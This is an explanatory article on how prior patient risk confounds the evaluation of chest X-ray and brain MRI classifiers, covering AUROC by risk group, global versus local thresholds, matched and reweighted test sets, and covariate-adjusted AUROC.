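The AUROC is lower in the high-risk group than in the low-risk group for every finding except fracture. Seven of the 13 differences are significant, and the same seven were significant when the team estimated risk from word counts instead of embeddings.

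Whether a difference is significant depends a lot on how common the finding is. The six findings without a significant difference are all present in less than 8% of images, while six of the other seven are present in more than 11%. The gap for "pleural other" (0.078) is larger than the gap for pleural effusion (0.066), but "pleural other" has too few positives to rule out chance. For pneumonia, however, the measured gap is only 0.015.

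One possible explanation for a classifier doing worse on high-risk patients, as with the hip fractures, is that their negative images are harder. Someone with long-standing heart failure may have a large heart and congested vessels even on a day without edema, and so look more like a positive case than a healthy person does. Wang and colleagues state this as a conclusion in their published abstract, calling such cases "a fundamentally more difficult visual classification task". They are more careful in the paper's discussion, where they give it as one of two possible explanations. The other is that the classifier relies on visual confounders that correlate with prior risk.

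Splitting patients into quarters by risk can't settle this. It also doesn't fully remove the confounder, because patients within the same quarter still differ in risk, possibly by a lot in the highest-risk quarter. Removing it requires the finer comparisons that the team made with matched and reweighted test sets.

### A simpler split by mentions

A doctor can see that an old note mentions atelectasis without using a language model, so Wang and colleagues also divided patients by whether any earlier summary contained a phrase linked to the finding, using an adapted CheXpert phrase list. For all 13 findings, the AUROC was higher in patients without an earlier mention, but the difference was significant for only three: atelectasis (0.831 against 0.757), lung opacity (0.768 against 0.724) and cardiomegaly (0.819 against 0.787).

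The effect may be smaller because the split was crude. The team searched for text strings without checking whether a phrase was negated, because the software for that was too slow on long summaries. For example, the paper describes a patient with a very low risk of pleural effusion (0.03%) whose earlier X-ray "showed no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", which counts as a mention of both.

For edema, the split hardly divides the patients. The specificities the team reports for the two groups imply that over 90% of the patients without edema had a mention of it in their earlier notes. Doctors routinely note whether a patient has edema in the legs, and the search would have counted those mentions too.

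### One threshold or one for each group

A classifier that flags patients needs a threshold. Wang and colleagues set theirs to give a specificity of 95%, in two ways. A local threshold gives 95% specificity within one risk group, so each group has its own. A global threshold gives 95% specificity over the whole test set and is the same for everyone. The results for edema seem to contradict each other:

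| Edema | Lowest-risk 25% | Highest-risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity with local thresholds | 0.595 | 0.299 |
| Sensitivity with the global threshold | 0.246 | 0.521 |
| Specificity with the global threshold | 0.991 | 0.871 |

With local thresholds, the classifier finds twice as large a share of edema cases in the low-risk group as in the high-risk group. The global threshold reverses this ratio. Pleural effusion follows the same pattern, with shares of 0.651 in the low-risk group and 0.442 in the high-risk group under local thresholds, and 0.391 and 0.690 under the global threshold.

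This happens because high-risk patients get higher scores whether or not they have edema, as the last row shows. The global threshold is therefore strict for low-risk patients, with false alarms for 0.9% of those without edema, and lenient for high-risk patients, with false alarms for 12.9% of those without edema. The same leniency means that more true cases are caught among high-risk patients.

A rough model makes the two effects easier to separate. Suppose that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, one for positives and one for negatives. The global results then imply these positions, in standard deviations above the average negative of the same group:

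| | Lowest-risk 25% | Highest-risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Average positive | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Global threshold | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Positives' and negatives' scores are further apart in the low-risk group, so its AUROC is higher. But the global threshold is well above the average score of low-risk positives and just below that of high-risk positives. The model predicts AUROCs of 0.88 for the low-risk group and 0.80 for the high-risk group, close to the reported 0.900 and 0.812, so the shift in scores is enough to explain the reversal.

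Medical researchers have long known this pattern from other tests. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test developed in a high-risk population typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a low-risk one. Most diseases are a matter of degree, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the cut-off. In a high-risk population, more of the healthy people are just below the cut-off and more of the sick are well above it. So the higher scores of high-risk patients may partly reflect real differences in their lungs, and don't by themselves show that the classifier uses a confounder.

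In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) respond to a study that found more missed disease in underserved groups on chest X-rays. In one of that study's datasets, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. They argue that with differences like these, a single threshold should be expected to give unequal error rates, even if disease looks the same in every group.

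Wang and colleagues warn that a global threshold may suppress performance in the groups where the classifier could do best. This is true of sensitivity, but lowering the threshold also raises more false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 low-risk patients (2%) have edema. The global threshold finds 5 of the 20 cases and raises 9 false alarms, while the local threshold finds 12 cases and raises 49 false alarms. Whether finding 7 more cases justifies 40 more false alarms depends on what happens to the flagged patients.

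The same results qualify the team's suggestion that these classifiers may be most useful for finding unexpected positives in low-risk patients. Despite an AUROC of 0.900, the classifier misses three-quarters of these cases with the global threshold, and about 80% of its alarms are false with the local one.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, measured this trade-off for rare findings on 78,946 MIMIC-CXR images. They kept a classifier's scores fixed and chose new thresholds to find more cases in whichever group had the most misses. The share of missed cases fell from 87% to 74%, while the number of rare findings flagged per 100 studies rose from 6.4 to 19.3. Because the ranking of patients had not changed, they conclude that a fairness report has to state how the thresholds were chosen. A sensitivity gap between risk groups is also hard to interpret without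 that information.

### Who is in the data, and what the labels record

All of these results come from one hospital and exclude patients without an earlier admission, which removed 44% of the images in MIMIC-CXR. New patients have no earlier notes to estimate a risk from, and the classifier could perform differently on them.

The labels are a more complicated problem because they come from reports, not an independent diagnosis. According to Johnson and colleagues, the radiologists who wrote the reports could see a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the X-ray, and earlier images. A radiologist who knows that a patient has heart failure may be quicker to report edema. The notes would then predict the label partly because both reflect the same history, and the AUROCs for text alone would overstate how well the notes predict the disease itself.

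Reports are also incomplete. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels from people who looked at the images with labels from people who read the reports. In one set of 650 cases, the image readers labeled every case for pleural effusion, but the two report readers labeled only 195 and 219, presumably because the other reports did not mention it. Wang and colleagues counted unmentioned findings as negative. This is usually right, but a radiologist may be more likely to mention a small effusion in a patient who has had one before.

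Even the findings that reports do mention are often disputed. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the labels of 120 MIMIC-CXR images. They agreed with fewer than half of the labels for pneumonia and pneumothorax, but with a much larger share of those for cardiomegaly. On 24 images, one radiologist accepted the label and the other did not, so some of the disagreement reflects how hard these images are to read.

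Errors of this kind could produce part of the gap between risk groups. Wang and colleagues counted "uncertain" as negative, so if radiologists hedge more often about high-risk patients, more of the true cases in that group are labeled negative. The classifier would then be penalized for giving those images high scores, and its AUROC would fall in the high-risk group even if it detected true cases equally well in both groups. Radiologists could measure this effect by relabeling a sample from each risk group without seeing the patients' histories.

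## Chest X-rays: the matched and the reweighted test set

Splitting the test set into three risk groups removes only part of the confounding, so Wang and colleagues also built a matched and a reweighted test set from the same 20,770 images, using the pre-test probabilities estimated from the earlier notes. The image classifier's AUROC fell by an average of 0.03 on the reweighted set and 0.12 on the matched set. Differences in risk alone probably can't explain why it fell so much more on the matched set.

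### One negative for each positive

The matching starts with a table called a cost matrix, which has a row for each positive image and a column for each negative one. Each cell holds the absolute difference between the two images' pre-test probabilities. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the smallest total difference, using each image at most once.

An invented example with three positives and five negatives is small enough to solve by hand. The row and column labels are pre-test probabilities, and bold marks the best pairs:

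| | Negative 0.02 | Negative 0.05 | Negative 0.12 | Negative 0.46 | Negative 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.02** | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Positive 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.28 | **0.06** | 0.20 |
| Positive 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.04 | **0.10** |

Each positive is first paired with its closest negative. The positive at 0.10 is paired with the negative at 0.12, but the positives at 0.40 and 0.50 are both closest to the negative at 0.46, so one of them has to be paired with the negative at 0.60 instead. Moving the positive at 0.40 would add 0.14 to the total distance, and moving the one at 0.50 adds only 0.06, so the positive at 0.50 is moved. The total distance is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.18.

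Always taking the closest remaining pair would have joined 0.50 to 0.46 and left 0.40 with 0.60, for a larger total of 0.26. With thousands of images, one such conflict can lead to a long chain of others, but the algorithm still finds the smallest possible total.

The five negatives in the example have an average risk of 0.25, but the three chosen average 0.39. The chosen negatives also have a higher average risk in the real data, because positives tend to have higher risks and the algorithm selects negatives similar to them.

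The algorithm pairs every member of the smaller group with one member of the larger group. For all 13 findings the positives are the smaller group, so it keeps every positive and discards most of the negatives. Pneumothorax has roughly 700 positives and 20,000 negatives in the test set, so only about one negative in 30 remains. Because the positives and their scores stay the same, any change in AUROC comes only from which negatives remain.

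### Checking the balance

Keeping every positive can force poor matches. Wang and colleagues give the example of a patient who had a pleural effusion and whose pre-test probability of having one was 0.92. Few patients without an effusion can have a risk that high, so the best available partner may not be close. A distance limit, often called a caliper, would drop such a positive, but the result would then apply only to positives that have a good partner.

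Wang and colleagues report neither a distance limit for the matching nor a table showing how well it balanced the two groups. The simplest check of that balance would be to rank the matched images by pre-test probability alone. If the matching worked, the AUROC of that ranking should be very close to 0.50.

A reader should also ask for the largest distances, preferably as ratios or in log-odds. A difference of 0.02 hardly matters between risks of 0.50 and 0.52, but risks of 0.01 and 0.03 differ threefold. "Pleural other" is present in only 1.1% of images, so pairs could look close in absolute terms and still be poorly matched for that finding.

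Other useful checks are whether the groups have similar ages, sexes and types of X-ray, and how many different patients the negatives come from. The number of patients matters a great deal here.

### Weighting every image instead

Reweighting needs no partners. Let *X* be the image, *Y* its label and *C* its pre-test probability. *P* describes the images as they came, and *Q* describes an imaginary population in which risk and label are unrelated. Wang and colleagues define *Q* by two conditions:

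- *Q*(*Y*, *C*) = *P*(*Y*) *P*(*C*). The share of positives and the spread of risks stay the same, but they are now independent of each other.
- *Q*(*X* | *Y*, *C*) = *P*(*X* | *Y*, *C*). Among patients with the same risk and label, the images look the same as before.

An image's weight is how much more common its combination of image, label and risk is in *Q* than in *P*. By the second condition, the image itself makes no difference to this ratio, so only the label and the risk matter. Their combination has probability *P*(*Y*) × *P*(*C*) in *Q*, and *P*(*C*) × *P*(*Y* | *C*) in *P*. Dividing the first by the second cancels *P*(*C*):

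$$w = \frac{P(Y)}{P(Y\mid C)}$$

The weight is therefore the overall share of images with that label, divided by the share among images with the same risk. This method is known as inverse probability weighting. If 10% of all images are positive, the weights are:

| Pre-test probability | Weight of a positive | Weight of a negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 | 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.10 = 1 | 0.90 / 0.90 = 1 |
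| 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2 | 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8 |

Unexpected results count for more, and expected ones for less. To compute the AUROC, multiply the weights of the two images in each comparison:

$$\text{AUROC}_Q = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_i\, w_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i \, \sum_j w_j}$$

Here *i* runs over the positives and *j* over the negatives, and *s* is 1, ½ or 0 as in the ordinary AUROC.

To see why this works, suppose 1,000 images have a risk of 0.02 and 1,000 have a risk of 0.50. The low-risk group has 20 positives and 980 negatives, and the high-risk group has 500 of each. A classifier that uses only risk correctly ranks all 500 × 980 = 490,000 pairs of a high-risk positive and a low-risk negative. It incorrectly ranks all 20 × 500 = 10,000 pairs of a low-risk positive and a high-risk negative. After weighting, the correctly ranked pairs total 490,000 × 0.2 × 0.918 and the incorrectly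 ranked pairs total 10,000 × 5 × 1.8. Both come to 90,000, so the classifier's AUROC is 0.50.

The weights can become very large when a patient with a tiny estimated risk turns out to be positive. About 23% of images show a pleural effusion, so a positive image with an estimated risk of 0.03% would have a weight of 0.23 / 0.0003, or 767. To limit this, Wang and colleagues clipped the probabilities, replacing any value below 0.001 with 0.001 and any above 0.999 with 0.999. The image would then have a weight of 230, which is still about 5% of the total weight of all the positives. Clipping makes the result more stable, but it leaves some confounding in place because images beyond the limits count for less than they should.

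Matching depends less than reweighting on how well the estimates are calibrated, because images with equal estimates still have equal estimates after the probabilities are rescaled. When the notes hardly predict a finding, the estimates are all close to the average and the weights are all close to 1, so reweighting can hardly change the AUROC.

### Two populations with different risks

Both methods remove the link between risk and label, but the resulting test sets have different distributions of risk. The reweighted set has the same distribution as the full test set. In the matched set, the positives and the negatives both have the distribution found among positives, whose risks tend to be higher.

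We can calculate how much higher from the Brier skill scores of the notes-based estimates (BSS). If π is the share of positives and the risks are well calibrated, then

$$\text{average risk among positives} = \pi + \text{BSS} \times (1 - \pi)$$

For pleural effusion this gives 0.23 + 0.132 × 0.77, or 33%. The table shows this average next to the image classifier's results for five findings:

| Finding | Average risk, all images | Average risk, matched set | Standard AUROC | Reweighted AUROC | Matched AUROC |
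|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 23% | 33% | 0.923 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
| Edema | 11% | 18% | 0.891 | 0.861 | 0.749 |
| Pneumothorax | 3.3% | 6.5% | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.722 |
| Consolidation | 4.0% | 4.7% | 0.818 | 0.798 | 0.641 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 2.6% | 2.7% | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.589 |

The classifier generally did worse on high-risk patients, so a set with more of them should have a lower AUROC even if the classifier uses no shortcut. This explains part of the difference between the last two columns.

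AUROC was significantly lower on the matched set for all 13 findings. The reweighted AUROC was also lower for all 13, but only six of the falls were significant. Judging by the confidence intervals, the six are atelectasis, cardiomegaly, edema, lung opacity, pleural effusion and support devices. These are the six most common findings, so their estimates are the most precise. This is why a fall of 0.021 is significant for support devices, while a slightly larger fall of 0.022 isn't significant for pneumothorax.

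Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second network, ResNet50, but the table of results contains an apparent copying error. Its standard column repeats the DenseNet121 values, including 0.801 for atelectasis, although another table in the appendix gives ResNet50 an AUROC of 0.738. As printed, the results show ResNet50 losing 0.089 after reweighting and 0.169 after matching. With the correct starting value, the losses are 0.026 and 0.106, the same as for DenseNet121, which supports the team's statement that the two networks behave similarly.

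### Why the matched scores may be too low

The result for enlarged cardiomediastinum is hard to explain by risk. Earlier notes barely predict this finding, and the average risk in the matched set is almost the same as in the full test set. Reweighting to remove the link between risk and label lowered performance by only 0.003, while matching on the same risk estimate lowered it by 0.118.

A shift toward riskier patients can't explain this either. The AUROC was 0.658 in the highest-risk quarter, compared with 0.589 on the matched set. For all 13 findings, the matched AUROC was lower than the AUROC in any of the three risk groups. The matched AUROC compares all positives with all negatives, not only with their partners, which can make it somewhat lower than the AUROC among patients with equal risk, but the same is true of the reweighted AUROC.

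A rough calculation for pneumothorax supports the same conclusion. It uses the bell-curve model that reproduced the edema results, in which each group's sensitivity and specificity at the global threshold determine its position. For the reweighted set, the model predicts an AUROC of 0.85, close to the reported 0.857. For a matched set, it predicts between 0.82 and 0.88, whatever the mix of low-, middle- and high-risk patients, but the reported value is 0.722. The model doesn't include differences in risk within each group, which could explain some of the gap, especially among the highest-risk patients.

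A likelier cause is that the matching selects other images of the same patients. All the X-rays from one hospital stay share the same earlier notes, so they have exactly the same pre-test probability, and the matching distance between them is zero. Suppose a patient has one X-ray labeled positive for pneumothorax and three labeled negative during the same stay. The algorithm would almost certainly keep at least one of the three, because if the positive were paired with an X-ray that had a different pre-test probability, swapping that X-ray for one of the three would reduce the total distance.

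Patients in hospital often have several X-rays, so most of the matched negatives may be X-rays of the positive patients on other days. Comparing two images of the same patient controls not only for prior risk but also for build, heart size, old scars and implanted devices. It therefore tests only whether the classifier can detect a change over a few days.

The labels are also less reliable in such cases. A radiologist reading a follow-up X-ray may write "no change" without naming the finding, and Wang and colleagues counted unmentioned findings as negative. A classifier that correctly gave both images a high score would then be penalized for the follow-up.

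The hip fracture study may have had the same problem. Its test set with random controls came from 275 patients, but its fully matched set, which had the same 207 fracture images, came from only 186. Closer matching seems to have selected more controls from patients already in the set.

The published results can't confirm this explanation, and an error in the matched analysis could also have lowered the scores. Wang and colleagues could test the explanation by counting the matched negatives from patients who are also among the positives, then excluding those negatives and matching again. If the AUROC for enlarged cardiomediastinum returned to about 0.70, images of the same patients would be the cause of the drop.

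Until then, the reweighted results are better evidence of how much prior risk contributes, because reweighting treats images from the same stay the same as other images with that risk. They suggest a modest effect, ranging from 0.003 for enlarged cardiomediastinum to 0.060 for cardiomegaly. The true effect could be larger, since the chosen text classifiers missed some of the information in the notes.

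### Calibration in a test set that is half positive

The matched set is 50% positive by construction. This doesn't affect the AUROC, but it makes a well-calibrated classifier look badly calibrated. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 images a probability of 10%, and 100 of them are positive, so its calibration error is 0. If an evaluator keeps the 100 positives and only 100 of the negatives, half of the remaining images are positive, but the classifier still gives each one a probability of 10%. Its calibration error is now 40 percentage points. Reweighting avoids this because it leaves the share of positives unchanged.

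Wang and colleagues report calibration scores for all three test sets. For pneumothorax, the average error is 0.011 on the standard set, 0.009 after reweighting and 0.155 after matching. The Brier skill score is 0.191 on the standard set, 0.146 after reweighting and −0.220 after matching. The change in the share of positives would by itself produce a poor score, so the negative value does not show that the classifier is worse than useless without clinical context.

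The published calibration scores also have a problem. Matching should worsen calibration most for the rarest findings, because their share of positives changes most. In the table, however, "pleural other", the rarest finding, has the smallest error after matching, at 0.062. The largest error, 0.444, is for "No Finding", which Wang and colleagues left out of their main analysis and which is positive for 34% of images.

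The sensitivities reported with these scores don't fit the earlier results either. At a global specificity of 95%, the sensitivity for cardiomegaly is 0.638 on the standard set, but at such a threshold it was 0.047, 0.193 and 0.403 in the three risk groups. The overall sensitivity must lie within the range of the group values, so the two tables can't come from the same scores. The calibration scores may have come from a different model or run, and they are not good evidence about the classifier in the AUROC table.

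### Shortcuts or harder negatives

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower AUROC on the matched and reweighted sets. One is that the classifier infers the patient's history from the image. A pacemaker, surgical clips or a drain can show that someone has been seriously ill, and a classifier that has learned this will give such patients higher scores whether or not they currently have the finding. This raises AUROC on a standard test set, where patients with such a history are more often positive, but not on a set where positives and negatives have the same risk.

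The other explanation is that high-risk patients without the finding look more like positives. Emphysema, for example, can leave large pockets of air in the lung that make a pneumothorax more likely and can also be mistaken for one on an X-ray. Even a classifier that relied only on signs of pneumothorax would make more mistakes on these patients, and matching selects more of them as negatives.

Both explanations predict higher scores for high-risk negatives, which matches the results at the global threshold. They also overlap. An enlarged heart, for example, is visible on the X-ray, is often recorded in earlier notes, and makes edema more likely. A doctor would consider it a legitimate clue, although it isn't edema itself.

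The team changed its interpretation between versions of the paper. In the discussion section of the first version, from September 2025, they wrote that much of the models' apparent ability might come from correlates of context instead of direct signs of disease. In the 2026 version, they say only that performance "may depend in part on" inferring the context, and that their analysis cannot rule out other causes, such as high-risk cases being intrinsically hard to tell apart. This describes the evidence better than the published abstract, where they treat the second explanation as established.

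Radiologists could help separate the two explanations by reading the matched images without the patients' histories. If the matched negatives are intrinsically harder, the radiologists should also do worse on them than on ordinary negatives. If only the classifier does worse, a shortcut becomes more likely.

Another approach is to change the image and see how the output changes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) did this with models that take both an X-ray and text, covering up the part of the image relevant to the finding. It found that many of the models relied on expectations from the text, and that models given only text could be about as accurate as those that also received the X-ray.

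The classifier in Wang and colleagues' study receives no text, but the same kind of test could show whether it uses visual traces of a patient's history. If its pneumothorax scores stayed high after someone covered the edges of the lungs, it would have to be relying on something else in the image.

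## Brain MRI and blood markers: what a score on matched pairs measures

A drop in a classifier's AUROC on a matched test set, as happened for hip fractures and chest X-rays, does not show that the classifier works worse for some group of patients. A classifier can rank patients equally well in every risk group and still lose a lot of AUROC once an evaluator matches on risk. Part of the loss can come from the way AUROC is usually calculated on matched data.

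### Comparisons within and between risk groups

Every AUROC is an average over comparisons of one positive case with one negative case. If the patients fall into risk groups, some comparisons are within a group and others are between groups. Let *p* be the share of the positives that are in a given group, *q* the share of the negatives, and *A* the chance that the positive has the higher score, with ties counting half. Then

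$$\text{AUROC} = \underbrace{\sum_{k} p_k\, q_k\, A_{kk}}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k \neq l} p_k\, q_l\, A_{kl}}_{\text{between groups}}$$

where *k* is the positive's group and *l* the negative's. Matching on risk spreads the negatives over the groups in the same way as the positives, so each *q* becomes equal to the corresponding *p*. If the negatives that remain are typical of their groups, the chances *A* stay the same and only the weights change.

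Suppose a classifier's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 within each combination of disease and risk status. Disease raises the average score by 1, and being high-risk raises it by 1.5. High-risk patients make up 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. The chance that a positive from one group outscores a negative from another is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the positive group's average score minus the negative group's, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

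| Positive case | Negative case | *d* | Chance that the positive scores higher | Weight, standard set | Weight, matched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | High-risk | 1 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Low-risk | Low-risk | 1 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| High-risk | Low-risk | 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Low-risk | High-risk | −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| **AUROC** | | | | **0.87** | **0.73** |

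This classifier has an AUROC of 0.76 in both groups, so it has no subgroup gap, but matching still lowers its AUROC by 0.14. Most of that drop, 0.11, occurs because the classifier can no longer use differences in risk to tell positives from negatives. On the standard set, 64% of the comparisons are between a high-risk positive and a low-risk negative, which are easy to rank correctly.

The remaining 0.03 takes the AUROC below its value in either group. The two kinds of between-group comparisons have equal weight on the matched set, but their effects don't cancel out. Risk raises the chance of a correct order from 0.76 to 0.96 in one kind and lowers it from 0.76 to 0.36 in the other. The gain is smaller because a probability can't exceed 1. A classifier that uses only risk starts from 0.50, so its gains and losses are equal and its AUROC stays at exactly 0.50.

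An evaluator who only compares the AUROC before and after matching can also miss a real gap. If risk and disease are unrelated before matching, matching on risk hardly changes the AUROC, however large the gap between the groups. To find a subgroup gap, the evaluator has to compute the AUROC within each group.

Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, use the same weighted sum with patients in place of risk groups. They evaluated programs that mark abnormal tissue in brain MRI by scoring each voxel, a small cube of the scan. For comparison, they also scored voxels by their brightness on FLAIR, a type of MRI scan that the programs did not receive, after standardizing the brightness within each patient. The AUROC of FLAIR brightness was 0.018 higher than that of a program called REFLECT when they averaged over patients, but 0.071 lower when they pooled the voxels of all patients. They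 suggest, but did not test, that brightness ranks voxels well within one brain but isn't comparable between brains.

### Adjusting for the matching variable

Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, conclude that an analysis of matched data must adjust for the matching variables, because unadjusted measures of accuracy can be biased. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, use simulated data to show that this bias can make accuracy look too high or too low. Their simulated test worked equally well at two study centers, but people without the disease had higher values at one of them. The pooled ROC curve was too high when 36% of the patients at one center and 83% at the other had the disease, and too low when the share was 50% at both, as it would be after matching.

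They propose the covariate-adjusted AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative with the same covariate value. It is calculated by finding, for each positive, the share of comparable negatives with a lower score, counting ties as half, and then averaging these shares over all positives.

In the example above, a low-risk positive with a score of 1.0 outscores 84% of the low-risk negatives but only 31% of the high-risk ones. Most negatives in the matched set are high-risk, so this patient contributes 0.42 to the pooled average, compared with 0.84 in the adjusted calculation.

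With separate risk groups, the adjusted AUROC is the average of the within-group values, weighted by the number of positives in each group. It is 0.76 on both the standard and the matched set, so estimating it doesn't require matching. Matching can make the estimate more precise, though, and Janes and Pepe find that in many settings matching is the most efficient way to use covariates to select controls. The adjusted AUROC can hide a subgroup gap. If the AUROC were 0.70 in the high-risk group and 0.90 in the low-risk group, the adjusted value would be 0.74.

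For a variable such as age, few negatives have exactly the same value as a given positive. Janes and colleagues describe one option: fit a straight line that predicts the score from the covariate among the negatives, then replace everyone's score with its distance from that line. This works only if the relationship is roughly linear.

They don't consider the adjusted AUROC clinically relevant, because a doctor never has to pick the sick patient out of a pair. They prefer to report sensitivity at a false-alarm rate that is the same for every value of the covariate, much like the local thresholds in the chest X-ray study. They estimate that one hearing test in young children finds 35% of impaired ears if 20% of healthy ears at each age and sex raise a false alarm.

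*Estimating the receiver operating characteristic curve in studies that match controls* (Fan, Pepe and Seymour, 2013) offers a simpler method for imaging studies with matched controls. The method fits a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts disease from the image score and the matching variables together, then computes the ordinary AUROC of its predictions. Fan and colleagues base the method on a theorem that the ROC curve of these predictions is the same as the covariate-adjusted one if, and only if, the matching variables alone do not predict disease, a condition that good matching creates.

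In the example, the regression would subtract 1.5 from the score of every high-risk patient. This leaves only the effect of disease and gives an AUROC of 0.76. In simulations, the simple method gave results close to the older, more complicated one's, with similar bias and precision.

How much the pooled figure understates the adjusted one depends on how closely the scores follow the matching variables. If the scores and the effect of risk are both roughly bell-shaped,

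$$\text{pooled AUROC, matched set} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{1-R^2}\;\times\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{adjusted AUROC})\right)$$

where *R*² is the share of the variation in the matched negatives' scores that the matching variables explain. In the example it is 26%, and the formula gives 0.73, the same as the exact calculation.

The formula suggests that pooling does not explain the main results so far. The hip fracture detector's AUROC of 0.52 on fully matched patients is pooled, but even if the matching variables explained 75% of the variation in its scores, the adjusted AUROC would be only 0.54. On chest X-rays, the AUROC for enlarged cardiomediastinum fell from 0.707 to 0.589 with matching. Pooling alone could cause this drop only if prior risk explained over 80% of the variation in the classifier's scores, which is implausible because the risk estimate barely predicts the finding.

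### What the image adds to prior risk

A doctor who already knows a patient's risk may want to know how much the scan adds to it. A matched set can't answer this alone, because matching removes the relationship between risk and disease. The same example shows how misleading the answer can be:

| AUROC of | Standard set | Matched set |
|---|---|---|
| Risk group alone | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Classifier alone | 0.87 | 0.73 |
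| Best combination of the two | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Gain from adding the classifier to risk | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The matched set makes the classifier's contribution look about three times its true size. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern with biomarkers in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*. Their matched studies underestimated how well a biomarker performed alone and overestimated its added value by a factor of 2 to 10.

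They also found cases in which matching wrongly reversed the ranking of two biomarkers. The same reversal occurs in the example if we add a second classifier whose scores rise by 1 with disease and don't depend on risk. Its AUROC is 0.76 on both sets, which is lower than the first classifier's on the standard set (0.87) but higher on the matched set (0.73). But the two classifiers are equally useful to someone who already knows the risk group, because either one combined with risk has an AUROC of 0.89 on the standard set.

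The missing information is how risk is distributed among all patients. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* addresses a similar problem by weighting sampled patients so that they represent the cohort they came from. Its tests use samples from 4,377 people in the Rotterdam Study, including one sample matched on estimated risk. The chest X-ray team could calculate the gain directly, without matching, because every image in their full test set has both a classifier score and an estimated prior risk.

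Matching can still be worthwhile when measuring a new test in every patient would be too expensive. In the simulations reported in *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case-control designs* (Bansal and Pepe, 2013), matching gave more precise estimates of most measures of improvement but less precise estimates of others. The benefit shrank as the number of controls per case increased.

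### Brain MRI and the matching tolerance

All of this assumes that the matched cases are alike. A wide caliper, or distance limit, leaves some confounding, and a narrow one excludes cases that have no close match. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee measured both effects in brain MRI.

The four programs tested on scans of 312 patients with brain tumors had trained only on healthy brains, and they flag whatever looks different. REFLECT, UCCD and cDDPM generate a healthy version of the scan and measure how much the real scan differs from it. AnomalyDINO compares small patches of the scan with patches from healthy people's scans.

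One test was whether the programs could pick out the scan slices that contain tumor. Each slice received the highest score of any voxel in it. The team calculated an AUROC within each patient and averaged the results.

The confounder here is the amount of brain in a slice. Tumors usually appear in large slices near the middle of the head, and a larger slice also has more voxels that could get a high score by chance. Ranking the slices by brain area alone gave an AUROC of 0.884, almost as high as the AUROCs of three of the programs.

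The team then adjusted for brain area by comparing each tumor slice only with tumor-free slices from the same patient that had a similar brain area. Slices counted as similar if they were in the same fifth by brain area, or if their brain areas differed by no more than a caliper, a set limit measured in standard deviations (SD) of brain area. The team also tried regression, which predicts the scores of tumor-free slices from brain area. Ranking slices by brain area served as a control, since it should score 0.50 if the adjustment works.

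| Slices ranked by | No adjustment | Same fifth | Caliper 0.2 SD | Caliper 0.05 SD | Most flexible regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain area alone | 0.884 | 0.691 | 0.668 | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| REFLECT | 0.887 | 0.754 | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.551 |
| UCCD | 0.907 | 0.759 | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.505 |
| cDDPM | 0.905 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.744 | 0.497 |
| AnomalyDINO | 0.598 | 0.619 | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.449 |

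No adjustment brought the control's AUROC within 0.02 of 0.50, the limit the team had set. The narrowest caliper came closest but kept only 46% of the tumor slices, compared with 59% for the wider one. Because the tumors are in large slices, each patient has few tumor-free slices with a similar amount of brain. When the team also matched on the slice's position, only 11% of the tumor slices remained and the control's AUROC rose above 0.9.

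The control also guards against bad adjustments. UCCD scores 0.769 with one method and 0.505, about what a program that detects nothing would score, with a regression. The regression's results aren't credible, because it also gives brain area alone a score of 0.719.

The control is a very strict test, however, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every tumor slice had, for example, 0.1 SD more brain area than its match, brain area alone would give an AUROC of 1.00. The same difference would raise the AUROC much less for a program whose scores rose with brain area but also varied randomly. If one SD of brain area raised the program's scores by one SD of the random variation, its AUROC would rise only from 0.50 to 0.53.

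The control's 0.668 therefore shows that some imbalance remained, but not how much the programs gained from it. They probably gained little, since narrowing the caliper from 0.2 to 0.05 SD cut the control's AUROC by 0.108 but no program's by more than 0.026. The comparison is imperfect because the narrower caliper also keeps fewer tumor slices.

A second check by Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee supports this. They replaced each patient's slice scores with those of 50 other patients with similar brain areas, but kept the patient's own tumor labels. The borrowed scores still tend to rise and fall with the anatomy, but contain no information about the patient's tumor. With the 0.2 SD caliper, the real scores outperformed the borrowed ones by 0.229 for REFLECT, 0.266 for UCCD, 0.271 for cDDPM and 0.124 for AnomalyDINO.

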